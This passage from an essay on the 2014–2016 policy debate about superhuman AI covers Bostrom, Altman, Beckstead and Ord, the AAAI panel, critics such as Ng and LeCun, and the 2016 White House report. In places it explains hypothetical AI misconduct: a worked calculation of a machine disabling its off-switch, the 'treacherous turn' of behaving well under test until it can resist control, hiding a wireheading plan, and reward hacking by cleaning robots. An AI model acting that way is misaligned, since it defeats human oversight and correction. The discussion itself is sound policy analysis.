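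Altman included the same remark by Rutherford in *Technology predictions*, a list of failed forecasts, and added the 2015 claim by "many otherwise smart people" that superhuman machines were a ridiculous idea. Lists like this are weak evidence because their compilers pick the failures. Altman's list also includes a confident forecast that Bitcoin would reach $10,000 by the end of 2014, which failed because it was too optimistic. The insurance comparison is also imperfect, since insurers know how often houses burn down and nobody had such a record for thinking machines. But the failed forecasts do support the narrow point that an eminent scientist's "never" does not justify treating the chance as zero.

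### Why a machine might resist correction

Bostrom defended the third step with two claims. One, which he called the orthogonality thesis, is that a machine's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a very capable machine could pursue almost anything. On this view, even a machine that recognized that its goal was foolish, or at least not what its makers had meant, would still act on it, because understanding what someone wanted is different from wanting it too.

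Orthogonality shows only that a capable machine with a terrible goal is possible. Engineers don't choose goals at random, so the argument also needs a reason to expect them to choose badly. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark took an example from a standard textbook that Russell had co-written. In it, engineers tell a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible, and the robot can empty its own container. It cleans up some dirt, dumps it on the floor and cleans it up again, for as long as it runs. The engineers should have asked for a clean floor. They can quickly see and correct this mistake in a vacuum cleaner. For a machine that acted across many areas of life, they would need to write down far more of what people value, and Russell, Dewey and Tegmark noted that nobody could yet turn even a body of law into a goal for a machine.

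Bostrom's other claim, instrumental convergence, is that machines with very different goals would have reasons to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how this could happen without any fear or malice. A machine will score 100 points if it finishes its task. There is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off first, in which case it scores nothing. Disabling the switch would cost it 5 points' worth of working time. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect

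$$0.9 \times 100 = 90$$

points. If it disables the switch, it can expect 95. A machine that only maximises its score will disable the switch.

The calculation applies only if the machine has information about the switch, can reach it, and plans far enough ahead for a shutdown to affect its choices. DeepMind's Atari player met none of these conditions, since it dealt only with the screen, the score and the joystick. The designers must also have left out anything that counts against disabling the switch. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark thought designers might learn to include it. They used the word "corrigible" for systems that do not try to avoid being shut down or given a new purpose, and considered research on such systems both useful and tractable. The third step therefore describes what would happen by default, and its proponents regarded it as an engineering problem that people might solve.

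Bostrom argued that trials like those governments run on weapons and vehicles might not reveal an AI's bad goal, because of what he called the "treacherous turn". An extract from his book, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* (Bostrom, 2014), illustrates this with a story. Driverless trucks and military drones cause some accidents at first but fewer as their software improves, and the public reasonably concludes that smarter machines are safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a sealed environment. It behaves better and better, so they let it out, but it had cooperated only while it was too weak to do anything else.

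An AI could start out with no plan to deceive people and form one later. Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time, the best way to do this is to be helpful and earn money. Once the AI is clever enough, it finds that it could achieve the goal more fully by putting electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. It might hide this idea for as long as people could still stop it.

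Realistic tests like those the Pentagon's directive required give useful evidence about a missile, because a missile does not behave differently when it is being tested. If Bostrom was right, such tests would give much weaker evidence about a machine that could recognise the test and had a reason to pass it.

Bostrom argued that a machine's good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of safety. He did not claim that it would be evidence of danger, which would have made his argument impossible to refute. But his account requires a machine to become good at deceiving people without first being bad at it. A less capable system might try to hide something and get caught, which would warn its makers before the stakes were high. Bostrom's claim that a machine would turn against people without warning is therefore less certain than the rest of his account.

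### Permanence and time

The fourth step has the least evidence behind it. Altman compared people with the bacteria on our hands, which we wash off because they get in our way, not because we hate them. A machine might likewise use up resources that people need without hating them. This comparison explains why a machine might push people aside, but not how. In Bostrom's account, the machine would first gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that every attempt to stop it would fail. It could gain that lead through an intelligence explosion, in which a machine improves its own design, each improved version does the same, and its abilities soon far exceed everyone else's.

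A machine in that position would still depend on power stations and factories that people run. How easily it could take them over or do without them depends mostly on how sudden the intelligence explosion is. If progress were gradual, several rival machines might exist at once, and people might learn from smaller failures. Altman thought things "could get out of control very quickly", but added that the change might be too gradual for anyone to notice.

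The advocates supported the fifth step by listing unsolved problems. One concerns machines that rewrite their own programs. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program will behave as specified, and they would like a machine to prove the same about its successor before switching over. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark explained that Gödel's incompleteness theorem is an obstacle, because a powerful formal system cannot prove by the obvious method that a similar system is reliable without becoming inconsistent. They did not know whether anyone could overcome this. Such problems can take decades to solve, so it made sense to start early. Some of the work might be useless if the eventual machines had a different design, but much of it, such as studying how learned concepts carry over to unfamiliar situations, would also help with ordinary systems.

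### A chapter for the chief scientific adviser

The case came closest to the British government in November 2014, in the first annual report of Mark Walport, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. Walport and Claire Craig, who directed the Government Office for Science, wrote a short main report with recommendations. The office's companion volume, *Innovation* (2014), collected twelve chapters and about two dozen case studies by outside experts, on subjects from flooding to electronic cigarettes. Chapter 10, *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (2014), was by Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord, both research fellows at Oxford.

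A notice at the front of the volume states that the "views expressed do not represent policy of any government or organisation." In his foreword, Walport described the chapters as personal views that had provided "important evidence" for his own conclusions. Beckstead and Ord were therefore advising Walport, who in turn advised the government, though their argument appeared in an official publication.

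Beckstead and Ord started with the benefits of technology. In 150 years the average British income had risen more than sevenfold and life expectancy had doubled to 80. These figures already include the effects of past accidents and mistakes, so innovation had clearly done more good than harm. But Beckstead and Ord worried about a kind of harm that the figures could not yet include.

They first argued that natural disasters are unlikely to finish humanity off. If the chance of natural extinction is $p$ per century, the chance of surviving $n$ centuries is $(1-p)^n$. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. With a risk of 1 in 500 per century, the chance of lasting that long would have been $(1-1/500)^{2000}$, or just under 2%, so the true risk is probably lower. *Homo erectus*, a closely related species, lasted about 18,000 centuries, which points to a risk below 1 in 5,000. (Beckstead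 and Ord gave the survival chance in this second case as under 2% too. It is nearer 2.7%, which makes no difference to the argument.)

Humanity has no comparably long record of surviving dangers that people create. Nuclear weapons were the first technology able to kill most of the world's population, and President Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Beckstead and Ord doubted that humanity could survive 500 or 5,000 centuries of such risks. They expected some new technologies to pose equal or greater risks in the coming decades, and discussed two of them, engineered diseases and AI, at length.

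### What the chapter said about AI

Beckstead and Ord distinguished narrow systems, such as Watson and share-trading programs, from general AI that could think and plan in every field that people can. They said general AI existed only in "very primitive forms". They reported that many people thought it could have catastrophic consequences in the coming century, while others were more sceptical. They then spent most of the section discussing which experts to believe.

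One piece of evidence was a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, who had written to the 100 most-cited AI researchers and received 29 replies. The median respondent saw an even chance that by 2050 a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents also assigned probabilities, totalling 100%, to five possible effects on humanity. Beckstead and Ord reported the median answers as 20% for "extremely good", 40% for "on balance good", 19% for neutral, 13% for "on balance bad" and 8% for "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". However, the 8% is probably an average, because the five figures add up to 100, which medians usually don't. If so, a few very worried respondents could have pushed it up.

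Beckstead and Ord warned readers not to take the numbers at face value. AI researchers are experts in building systems, not in forecasting their effects on society. Past predictions about AI had a mixed record, the percentages measured personal confidence, and 71 of the 100 researchers had not replied.

The other evidence pointed the opposite way. In February 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, had convened about 20 leading researchers, who were sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control over AI. Beckstead and Ord complained, fairly, that the panel had given no reasons for its scepticism and had invited none of the people who were worried. They concluded that because experts were divided, it was "impossible to rule out the possibility of a genuine risk".

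Beckstead and Ord treated expert opinion carefully, but they left out the third step of the argument. They mentioned that people might lose control of machines, but referred readers elsewhere for why a machine would do harm or why its makers could not simply switch it off. Their introduction described a different danger, that AI might give one country a decisive advantage over the others. They did explain how an engineered virus could kill people, and they cited laboratory results. In 2001, for example, Australian researchers had accidentally made a modified mousepox virus that killed 60% of infected mice, including immune ones.

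The evidence also came from a small circle. Bostrom had co-written the survey and directed the institute where Beckstead worked. Daniel Dewey, one of the three drafters of the research agenda, was a fellow there too, and Altman recommended Bostrom's book to his readers. Their documents were better described as versions of one argument, to be judged on its merits, than as several independent findings of the same danger.

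### Small chances of very large losses

Beckstead and Ord's argument did not need a reliable probability, because the stakes were so large. "Even an extremely small risk", they wrote, can carry an unacceptably large expected loss, meaning the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. They gave no figures, so the ones below are illustrative.

| Event | Chance in a century | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
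|---|---|---|---|
| A severe flood | 1 in 2 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Human extinction | 1 in 10,000 | 7 billion | 700,000 |
| Human extinction | 1 in 10 million | 7 billion | 700 |
| Human extinction | 1 in 1 billion | 7 billion | 7 |

A 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction is a far bigger problem than the flood, although extinction almost certainly won't happen. This is true even if a government counts only people alive today. Counting future generations, as Beckstead and Ord wanted, would make the difference larger.

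The table also shows the weakness of the method. The last three rows describe the same event, but the result varies by a factor of 100,000 depending on a probability that nobody could measure. Anyone could use the same multiplication to claim public money for an imagined catastrophe, if it were large enough. Beckstead and Ord tried to prevent this by requiring "a sufficient baseline of scientific plausibility", but did not specify how much is sufficient. Their point about divided experts helps here, because if a fair number of leading researchers take a danger seriously, a government has a reason to look into it that it does not have for an alien invasion. This is a weaker reason for expensive action, partly because nobody yet knew which actions would reduce the risk.

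### Why markets and states would do too little

Beckstead and Ord expected even a government that accepted all of this to do too little. Protection from extinction is a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they helped to pay for it. Suppose, again for illustration, that a research programme would cut a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction by a tenth. It would save 70,000 lives worldwide in expectation, about 640 of them British. If governments were willing to spend £1 million to save a life, the programme would be worth £70 billion to the world but only £640 million to Britain. If it cost £2 billion, the benefit to the world would far exceed the cost, but Britain would have no reason to fund it alone. Companies would do even less, since they could not charge people for the protection.

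The remaining obstacles were political. Any preparation would be speculative, so people would struggle to agree on what to do. The costs of regulation would fall on regulators and a few industries, which would notice them, while the benefits would be spread thinly over everyone and go largely unnoticed. Many of the people who stood to gain had not been born, so they could not vote.

A case study in the chapter, by Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, added a commercial reason to prepare. It concerned geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the planet's climate, which governments can avoid by doing nothing. They wrote that short-term profits would drive the development of some other technologies anyway, and that the task there was to steer it away from catastrophe. AI is probably closer to those technologies than to one that governments could simply decline to use.

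The recommendations were mild given the reasons for alarm. Beckstead and Ord asked officials to consider existential risks in horizon scanning, foresight programmes, risk assessments and policy research. For engineered diseases, they also wanted an intelligence service to watch for misuse and a mature system of regulation. For AI, they asked only for "deeper investigation" and a place in horizon scanning, and proposed no law, agency, budget or limit on research. An official could have accepted these requests without believing superhuman AI was likely, and a few civil servants could have carried them out.

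### What the main report took from it

In their main report, *Innovation*, Walport and Craig (2014) dealt with the chapter in one paragraph. They cautioned readers about "the 'Pandora's box' argument", that a new technology may set off unforeseen events that threaten the human race. They described the chapter's subject as a "very narrow class of risk", consisting of conceivable, high-impact events about which there is little evidence. They wrote that government should constantly scan the horizon for such risks, but that people had opened Pandora's box when they discovered fire and learned to work stone and metal.

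Walport and Craig accepted the main recommendation, horizon scanning, but in general terms. In the report, they did not mention AI or the reasons why states might do too little. They cited geoengineering as an example of a technology that needs international decisions.

Beckstead and Ord had argued that trial and error would not work for a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it. The comparison with fire does not answer this argument, because fire killed people in one house or one city at a time, and the survivors learned to build better. The fact that people have long survived technologies that could not kill everyone is weak evidence that they would survive one that might.

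The subtitle of both volumes was "Managing Risk, Not Avoiding It", and Walport and Craig had good reasons for the theme. They thought that officials, particularly in Europe, had come to treat the precautionary principle as a "stop sign" rather than a pause while evidence came in. Regulators get into trouble for allowing something harmful, but usually not for blocking something useful. Walport and Craig wanted officials to discuss specific uses of a technology, and to consider the downsides of inaction as well as action. This is sensible advice for genetically modified crops, because people can ask which gene, in which plant and for what purpose.

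Assessing a technology by its specific uses works badly for superhuman AI, which would have no specific use to examine. Walport and Craig also defined risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, so a hazard to which nobody is exposed, such as a kitchen knife in a drawer, poses no risk. In 2014 nobody was exposed to a superhuman machine, so by this definition the risk at the time was zero. Beckstead and Ord argued in their chapter that exposure might come suddenly and that preparation had to come first. Walport and Craig's rule about the consequences of inaction could have supported this argument, because failing to prepare is also inaction, but they did not use it that way.

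Walport explained his approach further in a speech in Germany that year, *Managing risk, not avoiding it*. He described the national risk register, which ranks dangers by likelihood and impact, and said it was only worth having to help prevent an event, reduce its effects, handle it when it came and clear up afterwards. Nobody could clear up after human extinction. He also asked how the regulators of 2014 would have treated electricity, which can kill anyone who touches a bare wire. That is a good question about excessive caution, but people could learn from accidents with electricity, as they could with fire.

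Some years later, *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, by Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, listed the chapter among the "early steps" on existential risk at the policy level. Ó hÉigeartaigh had contributed the geoengineering case study, so he was judging a project he had taken part in. The chapter was an early step in that a government office had asked for the argument and printed it.

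### Altman's proposal for regulation

Altman went much further than Beckstead and Ord. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and in the first week of March 2015 he published *Machine intelligence, part 2*, which called on the American government, and every other government, to regulate its development. He generally thought that technology was over-regulated. He also thought that such machines were probably decades away. He wanted regulation to cover both people who misused machine intelligence, for instance to disrupt financial markets or air traffic control, and accidents in which a machine acted unpredictably. It should do five things:

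- Observe progress, by looking for groups that were training or using significant machine intelligence, and by having companies periodically show regulators what their systems could do.
- Require safeguards beyond a certain point, such as computers with no network connection, human approval for each round of self-improvement, and outside review of some of the code.
- Require the first superhuman machine to do no harm to humanity, to detect other such machines under development without acting against them, and otherwise to have no effect on the world.
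- Give generous research funding to groups that complied, especially those working on safety.
- Provide a longer-term framework for people and such machines to live together.

The first of these was the most practical. Officials could ask companies what their systems could do without knowing how to make a machine safe, and the companies would not have had to reveal their methods. The safeguards were vaguer, since Altman never said where the "certain checkpoint" lay, and he doubted that they would stop anything except accidental errors. He admitted that nobody knew how to carry out the third item. It would also leave people to stop a rival machine by themselves, because the first machine could only detect it, and a company would have little reason to pay for a machine that only detected rivals.

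Altman cited SILEX, a laser method of enriching uranium that the American government had classified, as a precedent for government control of private knowledge. The comparison is useful, but it makes his case look stronger than it is. Few people have an innocent reason to enrich uranium, whereas photo libraries, banks and hospitals could all use the learning methods that might one day lead to a superhuman machine.

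Altman expected two objections. He accepted that his proposals were not nearly specific enough and offered them as the start of a conversation. He answered the fear that regulation would drive the work abroad by saying that "a little bit of regulation" would not overcome the large lead of American companies. That may be true of regular reports to an agency, but it is much less convincing for the safeguards, because a company that has to wait for human approval at every round of improvement could quickly lose its lead to one that does not.

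He also thought that the government had "broken all trust" with technology companies in the previous two years, so a new agency would have to do the work. His plan differed most clearly from the sector approach in making this agency responsible for AI at a certain level of ability, wherever it appeared, rather than for a sector such as cars or banks.

### The researchers' letter

The open letter of January 2015 had much wider support than Altman's plan, and its requests were much more modest. It came out of a private conference that the Future of Life Institute organised in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* that, at the conference, AI leaders met specialists in law, economics and risk. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge reported in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) that the letter had more than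 70 signatories on 11 January, and thousands more people signed later.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the letter published by the Future of Life Institute (2015), recommended more research to make AI systems robust and beneficial and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." Its signatories did not ask governments for a law, an agency or a pause. They mentioned "potential pitfalls", but not extinction or superhuman machines.

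The mild wording explains why such a range of people signed. Bostrom, Musk and Hawking did, but so did Yann LeCun of Facebook and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. A person could sign without accepting any of the five steps, because anyone who builds machines wants them to do what they are told. The long list of signatures is good evidence that leading researchers thought safety was a proper subject for research, but not that they expected a catastrophe.

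The more alarming material was in the accompanying research agenda, after pages on jobs, privacy, driverless cars and weapons. On policy, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark mostly asked questions, such as which policies were worth studying. They suggested judging policies by whether governments could enforce them, and whether they reduced risk and avoided stifling useful technology. They mentioned a proposal by the legal scholar Ryan Calo for a Federal Robotics Commission but did not endorse it. Some people still called the project "anti-AI", a description that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) rejected in a later version of the agenda.

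According to Stop Killer Robots, Musk announced on 15 January that he would donate $10 million for research grants, which the Future of Life Institute would administer. The research could therefore go ahead without waiting for government funding.

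## The case for leaving superhuman AI out of current policy

Many of the people who built AI saw no need for governments to act on these warnings. Few of them claimed that superhuman AI was impossible. They thought that officials could do nothing useful about it yet and might do harm by trying. They had four main reasons:

- No known method led to such a machine.
- Nobody could design safeguards for a system that nobody yet knew how to build.
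- Alarm would cost useful research and public trust.
- Fixing the failures of present machines was the best preparation for the failures of later ones.

### The Asilomar panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, set up a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term effects of their work. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who later responded to the public warnings about AI, were members. The panel conferred by email and phone for several months and met at Asilomar, California, at the end of February 2009.

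The panel's doubts about an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control came from the first of its three groups. Horvitz and Selman's (2009) interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, did not argue for these doubts in detail. They came closest to giving a reason when they compared the panel with an earlier meeting at the same place, Asilomar, where molecular biologists had discussed recombinant DNA in 1975, soon after a moratorium on that research. Horvitz and Selman thought the biologists had faced fast and urgent developments, whereas AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" that AI scientists themselves found somewhat disappointing.

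The panel still supported research on the subject. Members agreed that more work on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was. The panel also suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. Thinking an outcome unlikely is consistent with wanting to study it, but the panel proposed this reassurance before anyone had done the research.

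The other two groups dealt with nearer-term problems, and chose them well. They discussed privacy, smooth handovers between machine and human control, programs that explain their reasoning, and malicious software that learns about its victims. They also asked who would be liable when an autonomous system made a serious mistake, such as choosing the wrong medical treatment or the wrong target. Within a few years, regulators and diplomats were struggling with several of these questions.

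About five years after the meeting, Selman, one of the panel's chairs, recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* a general feeling in 2009 that the field needed careful study but that there was "no high urgency for immediate action". He reported that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. The main reason was that machine perception had started to work. He therefore regarded the panel's view as a judgement about the pace of research in 2009, and anyone who relied on it in 2015 was using old evidence. Horvitz had also kept the subject open through a long-running project, which he traced back to the panel in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

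### No known route

Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said in his best-known reply to Musk and Hawking that he saw no "realistic path" from the software he and his colleagues wrote to software that turned evil. The reply appears in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview that Robohub (2015) carried in February.

Ng's evidence came from machine translation. English-to-Chinese systems had processed almost all the existing parallel text in the two languages, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, but they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng inferred that people learn very differently from these systems, and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas".

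This is good evidence that the systems of 2015 learned inefficiently, but weaker evidence that they could not match people, because a machine may not have to learn as people do to perform as well. The winning ImageNet programs needed over a million labelled photographs, which no child needs, but in 2015 they scored higher than a trained person on that test.

The University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, as saying that programs could not read elementary school textbooks or pass science tests for fourth-graders (aged nine or ten). In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. According to GeekWire, Etzioni called it "nothing more than a fancy calculator" because it was good at little besides Go.

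Yann LeCun of Facebook doubted that fast progress would continue. Gomes, in *Facebook AI Director Yann LeCun on His Quest to Unleash Deep Learning*, asked him about the singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will race far beyond ours. LeCun answered that the first part of an S-shaped curve looks a lot like an exponential one. The standard S-curve shows why:

$$y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Long before its midpoint at $t=0$, the logistic curve $y=e^{t}/(1+e^{t})$ is almost equal to $e^{t}$. At $t=-5$ the two differ by less than 1%. Somebody who had only the early data could not tell whether growth was about to level off, which is a sound objection to extrapolating a trend to superhuman AI. But they also could not tell at what level growth would stop, and that might be well above human ability.

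All these arguments were based on the technology of 2014 to 2016. The evidence from translation and school tests no longer holds, because programs now do both well, but at the time the arguments gave officials a fair reason to doubt that superhuman AI was close.

Etzioni also argued that the warnings confused intelligence with autonomy, an objection that did not depend on when superhuman AI might arrive. To say that an AI would start doing what it wanted, he wrote, was like saying that a calculator would start making its own calculations. If he was right, even a superhuman machine could remain a tool. LeCun was also confident that people could stay in charge. City A.M.'s *Phew! Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat* quotes him as saying that "we would have to be very stupid" to let AI become an existential threat. Years later, after machines had improved, he still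 dismissed such fears, calling them "preposterous", according to TIME's *Yann LeCun*, and openly disagreeing with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, his fellow pioneers of deep learning.

The argument about autonomy addresses the danger shown in films, in which a machine becomes conscious and rebels, but a machine could be dangerous without having wishes of its own. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that worked on the control of advanced AI, told the White House in 2016 that researchers were instead worried machines would pursue their programmed goals "all too well", when those goals were not quite what people intended.

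It does need freedom to act, so Etzioni could still have replied that people should withhold that freedom. But people often have reasons to grant it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence described an "arms race" in financial markets to make decisions as fast as possible. In its own submission, it asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, so that people could oversee them. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces part of that submission. The association was sceptical about superhuman AI, but it did not assume that people would keep control unless they were required to.

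### Safeguards for an unknown machine

Ng said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might one day be overpopulated, he said, perhaps in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now." He repeated the comparison a year later (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*).

One of Ng's two points was about time. If a dangerous machine is $A$ years away and preparation takes $P$ years, the work can wait for $A-P$ years. If the machine is 200 years away and preparation takes 30, the work can wait for 170 years. If the machine might be only 40 years away, the work can wait for only 10. Ng thought $A$ might be hundreds or thousands of years, though he admitted he did not know.

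Defenders of early preparation mostly argued about $P$. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) predicted that human-level machines would arrive later than AI scientists generally expected. It still argued for starting work on safety, which it thought would probably take several decades of research and coordination, as climate change does. Dafoe and Russell made a similar argument in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), replying to Etzioni, who had published a survey in which most respondents said superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never come (figures in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*). They wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

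One commentator had already disputed the climate comparison in remarks printed with Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012), a reprint of the panel's findings. The commentator expected more and more people to work on advanced AI, "mostly for happy reasons", and so saw no need to call for help. That growth is plausible for research that improves a product, but less plausible for protection against a rare disaster, because no company can charge for that protection.

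Ng also said he did not know how to work on the problem. If most useful work has to wait until engineers know the machine's design, starting early achieves little, however soon the machine arrives. The subtraction above is valid only if preparation can begin at any time.

By 2016 there was a partial answer. Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford sent the White House four "shovel ready" research topics. One was how to remove an algorithm's incentive to resist interruption, and the institute had already published work on this with DeepMind. So researchers could define such problems and get results on simple systems, but nobody could show that the results would carry over to a superhuman machine.

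Ng's point is much stronger against regulation than against research, because a legislator who guesses the design wrongly may make the wrong safeguard compulsory, while a researcher who does so wastes some time. The American road safety agency had given a similar reason for not yet setting standards for self-driving cars.

### The cost of alarm

AI researchers knew that exaggeration could hurt their field, which had gone through "AI winters", periods when interest and investment collapsed. In the same interview with Gomes, excerpted in Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical*, LeCun blamed these on people who "claimed things they couldn't deliver". He was objecting to hype about machines that work like the brain, but warnings of superhuman AI also encouraged people to overestimate what machines could do.

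In 2016, Sven Koenig wrote to the White House on behalf of a society of AI researchers, warning that people who overrate AI may use it carelessly, and that when it then disappoints or hurts someone, the backlash reduces support for research. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, added that officials should not use alarming terms about a danger that nobody could quantify. Both were concerned about more than researchers' budgets, since a public scare could also delay self-driving cars or medical programs that might save lives.

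The strength of this argument depends on whether the danger is real, since a real danger may justify losing some research, and only indirectly on when it might arrive. The argument also applies more to alarm than to preparation. Dafoe and Russell compared it to accusing engineers who study meltdowns of forgetting the benefits of cheap electricity. *Accelerating AI* (2010), an American law review essay, proposed government support for AI research as the best way to keep computers from becoming an existential threat. MIRI advised the White House against "broad regulatory interventions". Altman had asked for regulation, but many others who feared superhuman AI had asked mainly for research.

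A related argument is that attention is scarce. In 2015 Ng called the displacement of workers the bigger worry, and the Carnegie Endowment (2023) later urged leaders to concentrate on AI's "more evolutionary problems" to avoid diverting resources. The argument holds no matter when superhuman AI might arrive, because ministers and legislators can only deal with so much at once. It is a good reason to keep superhuman AI from dominating a summit or a bill, but it hardly justifies refusing to fund a few researchers or assign a few officials, when the American government was already spending about $1.1 billion a year on unclassified AI research.

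The critics also had interests at stake. Ng and LeCun worked for companies that sold AI products, and Etzioni's institute existed partly to counter alarming messages, according to Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*. But people who warned of disaster also raised money by doing so, and neither side's motives show that its views were wrong. The critics also did not speak for the whole field. MIT Technology Review found that the direst warnings sounded overblown to many people developing AI, but Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* listed prominent researchers who shared the concern.

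### The White House report

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 12 October 2016, is the fullest official statement of the case. It came from the National Science and Technology Council, through which the White House coordinates federal science policy. After five public workshops and 161 written responses, the council's Committee on Technology concluded that distant worries about superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy."

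The committee's first reason was timing. It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that General AI, a machine that matches people at every intellectual task, was at least decades away. The covering letter called it "very unlikely" within 20 years. Some of the evidence didn't support that much confidence, since the report also cites a survey in which half the researchers saw at least an even chance of it by 2040.

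The second reason, if correct, would make the probability of disaster irrelevant for the time being, so officials would not yet have to decide whether Bostrom or Etzioni was right. The committee wrote that in the near to medium term, the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best way to build the ability to handle speculative risks was to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, while investing in research on longer-term capabilities.

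The report's discussion of a cleaning robot supported this well. The example came from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere. If engineers reward the robot for finding no mess, it might switch off its own vision. This is a small, harmless case of a machine following a badly chosen goal, and engineers can build it, watch it fail and try to fix it, which they cannot do with a superhuman machine. The Future of Life Institute likewise noticed that speakers at the White House workshops who put short-term concerns first were discussing some of the same issues that general AI would raise.

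Still, the claim that the policies are the same is too strong. Altman wanted outside reviewers to inspect code and people to approve each round of self-improvement. Nobody would demand either for a program that labels photographs, so if he was right about the danger, the two sets of policies differ. Bill Hibbard made a similar objection about openness in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*. He wanted transparency about the purpose and methods of all advanced AI, and thought the White House had recommended too little because it underestimated AI's future impact.

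Safety work on present systems may also miss a danger that appears only in more capable ones. At a White House workshop, Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University argued that the most effective way to avoid unintended outcomes was to list possible bad outcomes and test for each. This would catch the cleaning robot's mistakes, but it would be much less useful against Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist human control.

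The committee's words "almost" and "near-to-medium term" left room for such cases. So did its recommendations, several of which concerned the long term:

- The subcommittee on machine learning and AI should monitor progress and report regularly to senior officials, especially on milestones.
- The government should watch for milestones in other countries, and industry should tell it when one was likely to be reached soon.
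- The federal government should give priority to basic and long-term AI research.
- Professional societies should work towards a mature field of AI safety engineering.
- Agencies that use AI for important decisions about individuals should take extra care to check that it works and is fair.
- The White House should publish a further study of jobs, which it did that December as *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016).

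The request to industry resembles Altman's first proposal, that companies should periodically show regulators what their systems could do, except that compliance would be voluntary. Researchers had suggested several kinds of milestone, including a robot as good as a person at the full range of routine housework, a single method that could do work that had previously needed several, and progress on transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned from one task to learn another faster.

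Monitoring was the right addition to a policy that depended on timing, because it could show officials when to change the policy. But none of the three recommendations on monitoring set out what the government should do when somebody reached a milestone. The committee also recognised that competition might make companies more secretive, which would make monitoring harder when it mattered most.

MIRI called the recommendations on general AI "reasonable". In his reply to Dafoe and Russell, Etzioni wrote that the report had eased his worry about how the media presented Bostrom's work. Both sides could accept research and monitoring but disagreed about how urgent they were.

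### Obama's interview

President Obama gave his own version of this argument in an interview with *Wired*, published online the same day as the report. According to MIT News, he was guest-editing an issue of the magazine and chose to discuss AI with Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab.

According to Futurism's *Obama*, the US president worried that AI could eliminate jobs, hold down wages and increase inequality, though he was optimistic that people would find new jobs, as they had before. He observed that most people worried about being replaced by a machine, not about the singularity. He wanted government to regulate with "a relatively light touch" and invest heavily in research.

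He was also worried about security. Uproxx quotes his example of an algorithm whose only job is to "penetrate the nuclear codes" and work out how to launch missiles. If it taught itself and was very effective, he said, "then you've got problems." He had told his national security team to worry less for now about machines taking over the world and more about hostile states or groups breaking into systems. He saw this as an extension of existing cyber security work.

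President Obama was not very worried about superhuman AI, because he thought it was still a reasonably long way off. Splinter's *President Obama is worried about robots taking your job, not your life* reports that he distinguished the specialised AI already in use from the general AI of science fiction. He saw some sense in looking, as a precaution, for benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon". If it came over three or five decades, he thought "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and work out what to do.

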